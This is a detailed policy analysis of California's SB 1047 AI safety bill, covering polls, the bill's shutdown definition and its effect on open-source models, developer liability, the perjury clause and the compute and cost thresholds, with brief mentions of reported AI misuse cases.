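Events in 2025 strengthened their position. In May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological risks with its ChatGPT agent in July. In November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, and had broken into a few of them.

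None of these cases was a critical harm as the bill defined it. The two biological cases were precautions, and the hacking caused no known mass casualties or damage on the scale the bill specified. But the cases make it hard to dismiss the risks the bill addressed as speculation, and they weaken Li's claim that the bill would restrict innovation without providing a safeguard. They do not show that SB 1047 would have worked, since both companies took their precautions without it.

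The remaining disagreement is about when a legislature should act. Courts and lawmakers can wait to respond to a biased hiring tool until it has caused harm, although people are hurt in the meantime. A law meant to prevent a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid has to rest on forecasts. Gandhi drew an analogy to social media, where in his view Congress had waited while misinformation spread and young people's mental health suffered. The analogy's weakness is that lawmakers who regulate social media now can see what went wrong, while the bill's drafters had to guess what might go wrong with AI.

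Some people who cared mainly about present harms came to support the bill anyway. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gave the supporters' side after the veto, interpreted the union's letter as mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. The blog also quoted the socialist magazine Jacobin, which rejected the choice between immediate harms and existential risks and described the real conflict as "capitalism versus humanity".

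### What the polls asked

Supporters also claimed public support. Bauer-Kahan told KQED that AI regulation was "polling at astronomical rates", and Gandhi told the members of Congress that 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. Poll results depended heavily on the question asked.

According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the poll that produced the 77 percent figure in May. Respondents heard no argument against the proposal, which the question in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described as making companies test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" for safety risks. If a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General.

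Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national YouGov poll conducted in September, used almost the same description. This group, too, called itself a co-sponsor. The headline figure in its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), came from a second question, about whether Newsom should sign the bill, that had no "not sure" option.

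The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite slant. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) first told respondents that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs. He then described SB 1047 as a law that would require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". He gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety or the $100 million threshold. A Chamber representative told Lovely that the wording came directly from the bill, while Wiener said it described "a made-up bill".

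The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that lobbies for AI regulation, presented arguments from both sides. Respondents heard that the bill would require safety tests and create liability for catastrophes, that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents expected red tape, departing companies and damage to small and open-source developers. AIPI's *Poll* put support for the bill at 65 percent in early August.

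After critics objected to such polls, AIPI wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. The main question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* included the argument that the bill could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research.

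| Dates in 2024 | Sponsor | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters | 77% | not stated |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% |
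| 13–14 September | AIPI, with questions co-written by Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

The poll with Ball is the best guide, because a supporter and an opponent agreed on its wording. Its respondents heard an objection close to Li's about open source and still favored the bill by more than two to one. Another question, close to her complaint about present harms, set the supporters' case against the arguments that AI laws should focus on current harms, that the bill could concentrate power, and that long-term risks were a national matter. Voters sided with the supporters by 54 to 28 percent. Because the question combined three objections, the result doesn't show what they thought of Li's priorities alone.

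Few voters seemed to hold their views strongly. In AIPI's July poll, 38 percent were unsure how their representatives should vote on SB 1047, and 47 percent said a legislator's support for it would make no difference to their vote at the next election.

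## Would the shutdown rule have harmed open-source AI?

Li's objection to the "kill switch" is the easiest of her claims to check, because it depends mainly on how the bill defined "full shutdown." She feared that people would stop building on shared models that could disappear, and Marcus replied that she had misdescribed the rule. They disagreed about whether a full shutdown included copies on other people's computers. California lawmakers rewrote the definition twice in the summer of 2024, once before Li's op-ed and once after.

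### How the definition changed

Until mid-June, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model and its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession" of its developer or of a company running a computing cluster. The definition exempted models that people obtained under a license offered to everyone without negotiation. Open-source licenses work this way, but few readers would have recognized them in the convoluted wording. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". It also complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves.

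The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers, and on 18 June it replaced the definition. A full shutdown now meant stopping any of these:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The committee explained that a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than in the model itself. It also intended the rule to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. In its analysis, the committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

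LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a list of the bill's versions, dates the amended bill 20 June and the July text 3 July. The definition in the July text still applied the limit "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to covered models.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), includes the limit in the entries for both covered models and derivatives. The second entry reads "a covered model controlled by a developer", and the entry for derivatives is unchanged. LegiScan lists only two amended versions after the July text, dated 19 and 22 August, so lawmakers added the missing words about two weeks after Li's op-ed.

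### Wiener and a16z

The argument over those words had begun before Li joined it. In June, Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, warned that the kill switch and the safety tests could amount to a ban on open-source AI. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that he had never intended the shutdown rule to cover models outside the developer's control, and that the recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

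Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Li's startup, replied to Wiener on 2 August, four days before her op-ed. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, told him that his account of the rule was "not accurate". Ramaswamy argued that the rule's limit to models under a developer's control applied only to derivatives, so the rule applied to covered models wherever they ran.

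A respectable legal argument supports that reading. When lawmakers attach a condition to one item in a list but not to the item before it, a court may infer that they omitted it deliberately. On that reading, a company that published a covered model would have needed a way to stop it on every computer in the world. No company could do that, so the rule would have effectively banned publishing the largest models.

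The bill's definition of a derivative is a problem for a16z because it included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". Downloading a model's weights makes a copy and leaves the original on the company's servers, so the download is a derivative. The shutdown rule applied to derivatives only if a developer controlled them.

A lawyer for a16z could answer that the copy is also a covered model. The bill defined a covered model by the compute and money used to train it, and an exact copy has the same training history as the original. On that view, the copy would fall under both entries in the list, and the developer could not use the limit in one entry to escape the other.

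But this reading would give the limit very little effect, and courts usually avoid reading a law that way. Lawmakers would have written that developers need not be able to stop unmodified copies outside their control, and then required them to stop the same copies under another name. The entry for covered models must also have an implied limit. Taken literally, "a covered model" would include a competitor's model, and nobody thought the bill required OpenAI to be able to shut down Google's. The obvious limit is the developer's own control.

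Elsewhere in its letter, a16z noted that courts consider context, purpose and legislative history when a law's wording is ambiguous. The history supports Wiener, because the privacy committee wrote the definition and said in its analysis that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control". California courts give such analyses much more weight than a letter from one legislator, so Wiener's best evidence was the committee's explanation rather than his own.

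Wiener therefore had the better reading, but the July text was not entirely clear. His reading took several steps of interpretation, and a company about to spend more than $100 million on a model might not have wanted to rely on them. The definition needed repair, as opponents said, but they were wrong to present the most alarming reading as its plain meaning.

### What would have happened to a downloaded model

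Suppose a company trains a covered model, publishes the weights, and also runs the model on its own servers for paying customers. A student downloads the weights to a university computer and fine-tunes her copy to transcribe old handwriting, using far too little compute to create a new covered model. Under the bill she is not a developer, so she has no shutdown duty. The rule's effect on open-source AI depends on which of these activities the company must be able to stop.

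| What is running | July text as a16z read it | July text as Wiener read it | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company's copy on its own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The student's unmodified download | Yes | No | No |
| The student's fine-tuned version | No | No | No |

The student's fine-tuned version is the case Li described, a model that someone had spent months adapting. Even a16z accepted that the rule covered derivatives only if a developer controlled them, and a lightly fine-tuned copy was plainly a derivative under the July text. So on either side's reading, the company did not need to be able to shut down the student's version. On a16z's reading, fine-tuning would also have a strange benefit for her, because the company would have to be able to shut down her copy only until she changed it.

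Li could have replied that a shutdown switch meant for unmodified downloads would remain in the student's copy after she fine-tuned it. That is true in principle, but anyone who has the weights can run them with other software, so a switch in the company's software would not stop a user who wanted to get around it. A company that believed a16z's reading would have had little reason to build a switch. It would more likely have kept the weights private, leaving the student nothing to download.

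The shutdown rule posed a more immediate risk to paying customers who used a model through its developer's servers. If the developer shut the model down there, every product that depended on those servers would stop working. The bill's final text required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but not the risk to an ordinary startup. A startup with its own copy of the weights would not face this risk. The rule therefore gave anyone worried about losing access to a model a reason to build on open-weight models rather than closed ones, the reverse of what Li predicted.

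Ramaswamy had two other objections to the rule. One was that developers had to create the shutdown capability before training, when they could not yet know whether a model would be covered. He concluded that every model would need a kill switch. But coverage depended on compute and cost, and companies plan both before a large training run. The objection applies only to projects close to the threshold, which could add the shutdown capability at little expense.

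Ramaswamy also compared kill switches to encryption backdoors, which hackers can exploit as easily as regulators can. This would be a serious problem if developers had to hide a switch inside each published model. It is much less serious when a company stops its own servers, which any company running an online service can already do. An intruder who reached those controls could cause an outage, but the bill would not have created that danger.

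"Control" was also a less precise term than either side suggested, and the final text did not define it. A developer clearly controls a model on its own machines but not weights it has published. It is less clear whether it controls a model that a business customer runs on its own servers under a license the developer can cancel. The developer has a legal right to end that use but may have no technical means of doing so. Courts would have had to settle such cases, though few of them involve the openly published models that Li was defending.

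### Court orders and cloud companies

Under the July text, a model could go offline even if its developer did not choose to shut it down, because the Attorney General could ask a court to order its full shutdown or deletion. Andreessen Horowitz warned that businesses relying on a covered model might suddenly lose access to it. The firm did not mention that the text allowed such orders only in cases of actual harm or an imminent threat.

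An order of this kind would also have had limited effect on an open-weight model. A court could make the company delete its own copies and take down its download page, but the student in the example was not a party to the case and would still have her copy, as would everyone else who had downloaded the weights. The model might be harder for new users to get, and the company would probably stop issuing fixes. Both would hurt people who use open models, but much less than losing months of work.

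The August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion from the section on remedies. The final text allows "injunctive or declaratory relief" and any other relief a court considers appropriate. This was a smaller concession than it appears, because a judge could still have ordered a shutdown under those general words. The requirement of actual harm or an imminent threat now applied to the main civil penalty but no longer to injunctions, so developers would have had to rely on the ordinary rule that a court needs a good reason to grant one.

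The bill also imposed a shutdown duty on companies that run large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using "to train or operate models", regardless of who had developed the models. If a large business ran a downloaded open-weight model on rented machines, the cloud company would have needed the ability to stop the business's copy.

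The rule's reach was narrow, however. The final text defined a computing cluster as a set of closely connected machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 days. A leading AI chip of 2024 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so such a cluster would need about 100,000 of them. A student who rented eight of these chips would need about 400 years to reach 10^26 operations. The bill was carelessly drafted in that it set no time limit within which a customer's resources had to be capable of training a covered model, but it is hard to believe that a court would have applied it to resources that needed centuries to do so.

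Cloud companies can already cut off customers, for instance for not paying. The bill required operators to be able to do this promptly, but it did not list occasions on which they had to do it. The duty would have changed nothing for most people who work with open models, because only a few customers were large enough to trigger it. For those customers, it would have formalized a power that their supplier already had.

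### Would companies still have published their weights?

The bill would have required developers to consider, before publishing a covered model, what other people might turn it into. This requirement provides the strongest case for Li's conclusion, though she did not connect it with open source.

In the final text, the shutdown rule and the duties to protect against tampering and report incidents applied to derivatives only if the developer controlled them. Lawmakers therefore knew how to exclude other people's copies, but they did not exclude them from the duties that determined whether a company could release a model. The tests, the safeguards and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk all covered derivatives in general. The July text had the same basic structure.

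These duties applied equally to open and closed models, but developers of open-weight models would have had fewer ways to meet them. A company that keeps its weights private can filter users' requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model, and the bill expressly required developers to assess this kind of modification.

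Under the bill, someone could fine-tune a covered model with almost a third of the compute of the smallest covered training run before responsibility passed to them. Until then, the first developer had to answer for the model's safety, and the privacy committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible." By the committee's figures for OpenAI's models, one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of original training could be enough to start changing a model's behavior. The committee's answer was to let the state revise the compute thresholds from 2027, which would have left developers with the problem until then.

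A developer could have tried to meet the duty by testing its model before release. Its staff would have removed the safeguards, fine-tuned the model on dangerous material, and checked whether it then gave meaningful help with, for example, a biological weapon. If the model gave such help, the company would have needed safeguards that survive tampering or had to keep the weights private. Otherwise, it could have published the weights.

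Supporters could fairly say that the bill was meant to make companies withhold some models. On Bengio's view of open models, the law should make a company withhold a model that could help kill thousands of people, and preventing that harm justifies the loss to open source. Li did not address this argument.

The harder cases are models that are probably safe. Tests show only what the testers managed to get a model to do, and outsiders may later find better methods. A company with a closed model can respond by adding a filter, but the publisher of an open model has to decide whether to release it without knowing what those methods will be, and cannot reverse the decision. The publisher may also earn nothing directly from the release, so even a small legal risk could deter it. Some companies might therefore have withheld models that the bill allowed them to publish. This is a plausible version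 of Li's fear, and it does not depend on misreading the shutdown rule.

Publishing a model's weights could also have required its developer to file paperwork indefinitely. The final text required an annual statement of compliance for as long as the model remained "available for commercial or public use". A company can end this obligation for a closed model by retiring it, but published weights may stay available on other people's websites for decades, whatever the company does. The bill's drafters may not have intended this, and a court might have read the clause more leniently, but it set no end date for open models.

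SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against an unreasonable risk that changes to their models would lead to a critical harm, but not to stop people from modifying published models. Critics sometimes overstated this duty. For example, Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* described it as a requirement to "prevent downstream modifications" of large open models.

Meta had the most at stake among American companies because it published the most capable American open-weight models. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and complained that it relied on standards that did not exist, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta was campaigning against the bill, so its warning is weak evidence of what it would have done. Still, Meta would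 have decided whether to keep publishing its models, and the law could have deterred it even if its objections were mistaken.

The shutdown rule would not have affected any open-weight model available in August 2024. The bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. Andreessen Horowitz counted that model among three trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but that was the bill's limit for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Students could have gone on studying and modifying every model they already had, so Li's prediction that the bill would "devastate" open source is difficult to defend, at least in the short term.

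The firm also cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a successor to Meta's model would have passed 10^26 operations in about eight months, and the bill would have covered it if training also cost more than $100 million. In open source, the shutdown rule would therefore have affected the next generation of the largest models. How much it affected them would have depended on how dangerous they turned out to be and how cautious their developers were. Neither Li nor her critics estimated the size of this effect.

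Wiener had pointed to other provisions as proof of his support for open source, including an advisory council and a seat for the open-source community on the new state board. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained "no specific benefits or protections" for open models, apart from possible tax credits that would need a separate law. The firm's lawyers feared that the council's guidelines would become one more standard for courts to apply. The lawyers were right that a seat on a board does not protect a company from a lawsuit. But the bill's limit on shutting down derivatives did protect open models, and the firm had described that limit one page earlier.

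The August amendments eased the shutdown rule much more than they reduced the legal risk of publishing a model. They changed the developer's standard from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care, which was more familiar to courts, but the duty still covered copies that strangers had modified. They also added a threshold under which a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a student's version and almost every other cheap modification, including fine-tuning that removed safeguards.

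Developers probably could not have relied on this. The bill's final text still required them to describe in detail how their tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which it defined to include fine-tuning, however much it cost. Lawmakers had removed the ambiguity behind Li's complaint about the kill switch, but a company deciding whether to publish its largest model would still have had to consider what its most dangerous users could do with it.

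## Would developers have been liable for other people's misuse?

Li wrote that if someone misused an AI model, SB 1047 would hold "the party responsible and the original developer" liable. Opponents had made similar claims since June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, on a16z's website, Midha (2024) wrote that developers would be liable for the "downstream use or modification" of their models. Y Combinator argued in a letter, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), that responsibility should rest with the people who abuse AI tools, because developers cannot predict every application. The day after Li's op-ed, Lofgren made the same charge as Li in her letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She expected developers to stop releasing open models in response.

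Half of Li's sentence has no basis in the bill, which created no liability for a criminal who misused a model, because other laws already dealt with such people. SB 1047 put duties on developers of covered models and on companies that run large computing clusters. a16z (2024) listed federal laws against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and concluded that the bill was unnecessary. But those laws punish attackers and do little about a company that carelessly gives an attacker the means, which was the problem Wiener wanted to address.

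### How a developer could become liable

The other half of Li's sentence leaves out most of the conditions for liability. Under the California Legislature's July text, a developer would have been liable for failing in one of its duties, whether or not anyone misused the model. If it had met all its duties, someone else's misuse would not have made it liable.

The bill's duties applied only to covered models, and the main ones concerned only the risk of critical harm. If a swindler used a covered model to write fraudulent emails, or a teenager used one to make deepfakes of a classmate, the bill gave nobody a claim against the developer. Li's complaint that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes depends on this limit, because a law that held developers liable for every misuse would have covered deepfakes too.

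The limit on liability was not perfectly clear, because the bill's definition of critical harm included "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Developers could have planned for the weapons and cyberattacks the bill named, but they would have had to guess what else a court might count as critical harm.

The model also had to contribute to the harm. In the July text, a critical harm was one that a covered model or its derivative had "caused or enabled". "Enabled" is broad enough to cover a word processor used to write a ransom note. In the final text, the Legislature changed the phrase to "caused or materially enabled", which better fits a requirement that the model make a real difference.

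Both versions excluded harm from information that people could get elsewhere, and harm from other software if the model had not materially contributed to it. If hackers had used a model only to translate the menus of an attack program that already worked, the model's developer would not have been liable for the attack.

The August amendments narrowed the exclusion for public information to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill would therefore cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into a plan for a biological weapon, even though every paper was public. On this point, the final text exposed developers to more liability than the version Li criticized.

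Lawmakers also added a third exclusion, for harms not caused or materially enabled by the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model. The sponsors gave the example of a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the bad actor could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be liable. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. That prediction was sensible, but the bill did not use the phrase, and a court could have found that a model materially enabled a harm even if the attacker could have caused it without the model.

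### A $600 million cyberattack

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model, and criminals then attack a regional power grid, causing $600 million in damage. The damage is large enough for the attack to count as a critical harm, provided the model gave the criminals precise instructions. The company's liability depends on how it behaved and how much the model helped.

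| What happened | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The company took the required precautions, but the criminals found a way around them | No liability | No liability |
| The company skipped its safety tests, but the criminals used instructions that anyone could find online | Penalty of up to $15 million for skipping the tests | Probably no penalty |
| The company skipped tests that would have revealed the danger, and the model gave the criminals help they could not get elsewhere | Penalty of up to $15 million, plus damages | Penalty of up to $15 million, plus damages |
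| The company skipped its safety tests, but nobody attacked anything | Penalty of up to $15 million | No penalty unless the violation posed an imminent threat |

The $15 million was the maximum penalty for a first violation, 10 percent of the cost of the training compute. The maximum for a later violation was 30 percent, or $45 million. The July text allowed these penalties for any violation from 2026 on. Under the final text, the violation had to cause death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a smaller attack could have led to a penalty if the company's carelessness had caused it.

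Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) said that, after the August amendments, the Attorney General could sue only if critical harm had occurred or was imminent. That overstates the change, because the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order a company to run tests it had skipped.

Neither version explained how to count violations. A company that skipped its tests, installed no safeguards and released a dangerous model would arguably have broken the law three times. An aggressive prosecutor might have asked for $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for each of the other two, a total of $105 million, but a court might have treated all three as one violation. The final text capped the total for related violations by cloud companies and auditors at $10 million but had no such cap for developers.

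Even $105 million is far less than the $600 million of damage, so the company's larger risk was an award of damages. Both texts allowed "monetary damages" and punitive damages. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. An earlier version had provided damages "to persons aggrieved", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June, but the July text dropped those words. The final text sent penalties to a state enforcement fund but did not specify who would receive damages. It is uncertain whether the Attorney General could have collected the full $600 million for the grid's owners and customers.

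Victims could not have sued a developer under SB 1047 because, apart from the whistleblower rules, only the Attorney General could enforce a developer's duties. But the bill did not change victims' existing rights, and it might have made their suits easier to win. California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law aims to prevent, and a court might have applied this rule to a developer that broke SB 1047.

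### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Li's main reason for fearing liability was that no developer can "predict every possible use" of a model. Marcus answered that the bill did not require such foresight. It required developers to put "reasonable safeguards" in place against a few severe harms, but not to eliminate the risk.

Marcus quoted the July text correctly, but that text also required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This standard was stricter because assurance concerns the result, and a developer might do everything that other careful developers did and still be unable to give that assurance, since nobody knew how to test such models thoroughly.

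Some opponents exaggerated the standard. According to Brookings, the Caltech letter called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible", although the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. a16z had the better criticism, which was that the bill gave no guidance on what the phrase did mean. Courts might have settled the meaning over the years, but the firm thought the uncertainty would have a "chilling effect" on developers in the meantime.

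The final text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," the usual negligence standard, which concerns the developer's conduct. In the example, the Attorney General would have had to show that a reasonable company would have tested more or added stronger safeguards. Showing that the company's tests had failed to predict the attack would not have been enough.

Lawmakers made a smaller change in the same direction to the rule on releasing models. The July text prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the final text changed "can" to "will". Developers no longer had to worry that a court would treat a dangerous capability as a violation even if no one was likely to use it.

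The final text also listed four considerations for judging a developer's care:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

These factors would have helped a company plan, though none was conclusive. Comparing a company with other developers would have made an unusually careless one easier to identify, but if the whole industry had weak protocols, a weak protocol would have looked normal.

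Brookings concluded that the new standard, "reasonable care," probably required less rigor and gave companies more legal certainty. That seems right, although the standard was less settled than its long history suggests, because courts had applied it for centuries to people such as careless drivers and landowners but never to the developer of an AI model that helped someone attack a power grid.

### The perjury clause

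The July text required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate misuse. Li did not say this, but the idea made the liability she described sound more frightening.

The claim about perjury was wrong. To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must prove that the person willfully stated something they knew to be false. Wiener had told Y Combinator and a16z that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and an incorrect prediction about a model was not perjury either.

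a16z accepted that perjury had to be willful but thought the certificate itself was the problem. An officer would have to describe the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. These are judgments about the future. The firm feared that an officer who omitted some dire but improbable outcome might face prosecution.

An officer who had never thought of an outcome could not have lied about it. But an officer might read an employee's warning, consider the danger negligible and leave it out of the certificate. If the danger turned out to be real, a prosecutor might argue that the officer knew the certificate was false. The officer would have a strong defense but could still reasonably fear a criminal investigation.

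The firm also said that no software developer had ever had to certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before the product was commercially available. But the July text made the first certificate due within 30 days after a model's release, not before it.

The August amendments replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" and removed the perjury penalty. A false statement would instead have fallen under California's existing rules on false documents, which Brookings described as civil liability. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference because prosecutors rarely charge perjury or win convictions for it.

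One of a16z's objections was that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative. Companies would have had nearly the same reason to do this after the change, because the final text still required the same assessments of harm and risk.

### What negligence law already required

Bengio wrote that the charge that SB 1047 would punish developers "does not hold up to scrutiny". Supporters' main legal argument was that developers already had the duty Li objected to. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, requires everyone to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* argued that the bill made this duty clearer for developers.

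a16z replied that existing liability was much more limited. Most people use software under a contract with its developer. When a customer loses only money, California's economic-loss rule generally prevents the customer from suing for negligence and leaves the matter to the contract. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 decision of the California Supreme Court. It also argued that the bill's technical duties, large penalties and shutdown orders went well beyond tort law.

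The economic-loss rule protects developers better against suits by disappointed customers than against suits by victims of a catastrophe. The owner of the power grid in the example has no contract with the AI company. If the attack destroys the owner's transformers, the rule does not apply because the loss is property damage. The rule also does not apply to people who are injured or killed. It might bar a suit by a shop that only lost sales during the blackout. SB 1047 allowed damages without mentioning the rule, so it might have made the developer liable for losses that tort law leaves with the victims.

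The bill would also have restricted the contracts that a16z relied on. It would have voided any term that waived a developer's liability for violations or shifted it to customers in return for access to a model. Courts could also have disregarded corporate structures set up to avoid liability.

Tort law on AI was itself unsettled. A developer could argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause of the harm, and a court would then have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. In October 2024, soon after the veto, the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of American law, approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It is meant to guide courts in assigning responsibility for harm that AI systems cause.

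*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, supports parts of both arguments. He agrees with the bill's supporters that tort law governs the most advanced AI models by default, and he defends negligence as the main basis for liability. But he proposes that courts extend developers' duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, which implies that a16z was right about a gap in existing law.

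According to Ramakrishnan, courts have begun to hear the first large group of tort suits over such models, including suits over suicides that families blame on chatbots. These suits concern harm to a model's own users, so they do not settle whether a developer is liable for a crime someone else commits with its model. They do show that anyone harmed can bring a claim against a developer, even for harms far smaller than those SB 1047 covered.

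Supporters were therefore right that the basic duty was not new, but the bill seems to have done more than clarify it. Tort law normally applies only after an injury. SB 1047 required tests, audits and reports in advance, and it let the state enforce those requirements. Ramakrishnan gives a reason to want such rules: a developer that fears lawsuits may avoid investigating its model's dangers, because a victim could use the findings against it. Making the tests compulsory leaves the developer less freedom to avoid them.

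### The argument that the bill was too weak

Some legal scholars thought developers should have been liable more often. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Gabriel Weil (2024) called the safety rules in an earlier version of the bill reasonable, but he objected that developers would have to pay only if the state could prove their precautions had been inadequate. Since nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, the state might not be able to point to a better precaution.

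Weil wanted strict liability, under which the company in the example would owe compensation however careful it had been. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. A company that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for safety methods that no regulator has thought of, when it might otherwise stop after completing a list of required duties.

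He also thought penalties should not be based on a model's training cost, which is easy to calculate but may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. In the example, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $15 million whether the model could help someone black out one city or start a pandemic. The worst accidents could also bankrupt a developer, leaving it unable to compensate victims. Weil therefore proposed compulsory insurance and punitive damages based on the size of the risk, even when a model had caused only limited harm.

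These criticisms apply to the later versions too. The July text still required the state to prove a violation, and the change to reasonable care took the bill further from what Weil wanted. In 2025, amendments to SB 53, Wiener's next bill on the subject, went further still in that direction by cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

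Weil argued that strict liability need not deter useful work, because a developer whose model does more good than harm should be able to pay for the harm and still make a profit. This argument works best for a company that can charge for most of the good its model does. A company that gives away an open-weight model receives little of the benefit but would have to pay for all the damage. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason, since it lets a court weigh an activity's benefits to other people. His argument supports Li's concern for open models, but also the standard of reasonable care that SB 1047 adopted.

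### What remains of the claim about budding coders

Li's op-ed was right about the July text if she meant only that a developer could sometimes be liable for harm that someone else did, but wrong if she meant that any misuse would make the original developer liable. The July text gave developers reason to worry because "reasonable assurance" was vague, "enabled" was broad, and a company could owe millions of dollars for a violation that had hurt nobody. The August amendments addressed all three problems. Under the final text, a developer would have faced the main civil penalty only if its own violation had caused injury, death, theft or harm to property, or had posed an imminent threat to public safety.

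Her mention of "budding coders and entrepreneurs" is the least accurate part of the claim. Brookings included it among the misrepresentations of the bill, because SB 1047 would have imposed duties only on developers that had used enormous and expensive amounts of computing power. Under the bill, a student or new startup could have built an application on someone else's covered model without having to predict its uses. The bill would also have protected the startup by barring the model's developer from using its terms of service to make the startup pay for the developer's own violations.

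The bill could still have affected small companies by making large developers more cautious. To reduce its legal risk, a large developer might have refused more requests, checked its customers more closely or kept its weights private. Lofgren described this danger more accurately in her letter than Li did in her op-ed, because she explained that small companies depend on bigger ones to make advanced models available. The entrepreneurs in Li's op-ed were not at risk of liability for a stranger's cyberattack, but they could have lost access to a model if its developer restricted it to avoid that liability.

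## Would universities and small companies have been covered?

SB 1047 had no exemption for universities, nonprofits or startups. It relied on compute and cost thresholds to leave them out. Li called those thresholds arbitrary and treated them as alternatives, but a model had to exceed both, which matters a great deal for universities.

### How the thresholds worked

The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Computing gets cheaper over time, so under the operations threshold alone, universities might eventually have been covered without spending more. With the cost threshold, cheaper chips alone could never have brought a university or startup under the bill.

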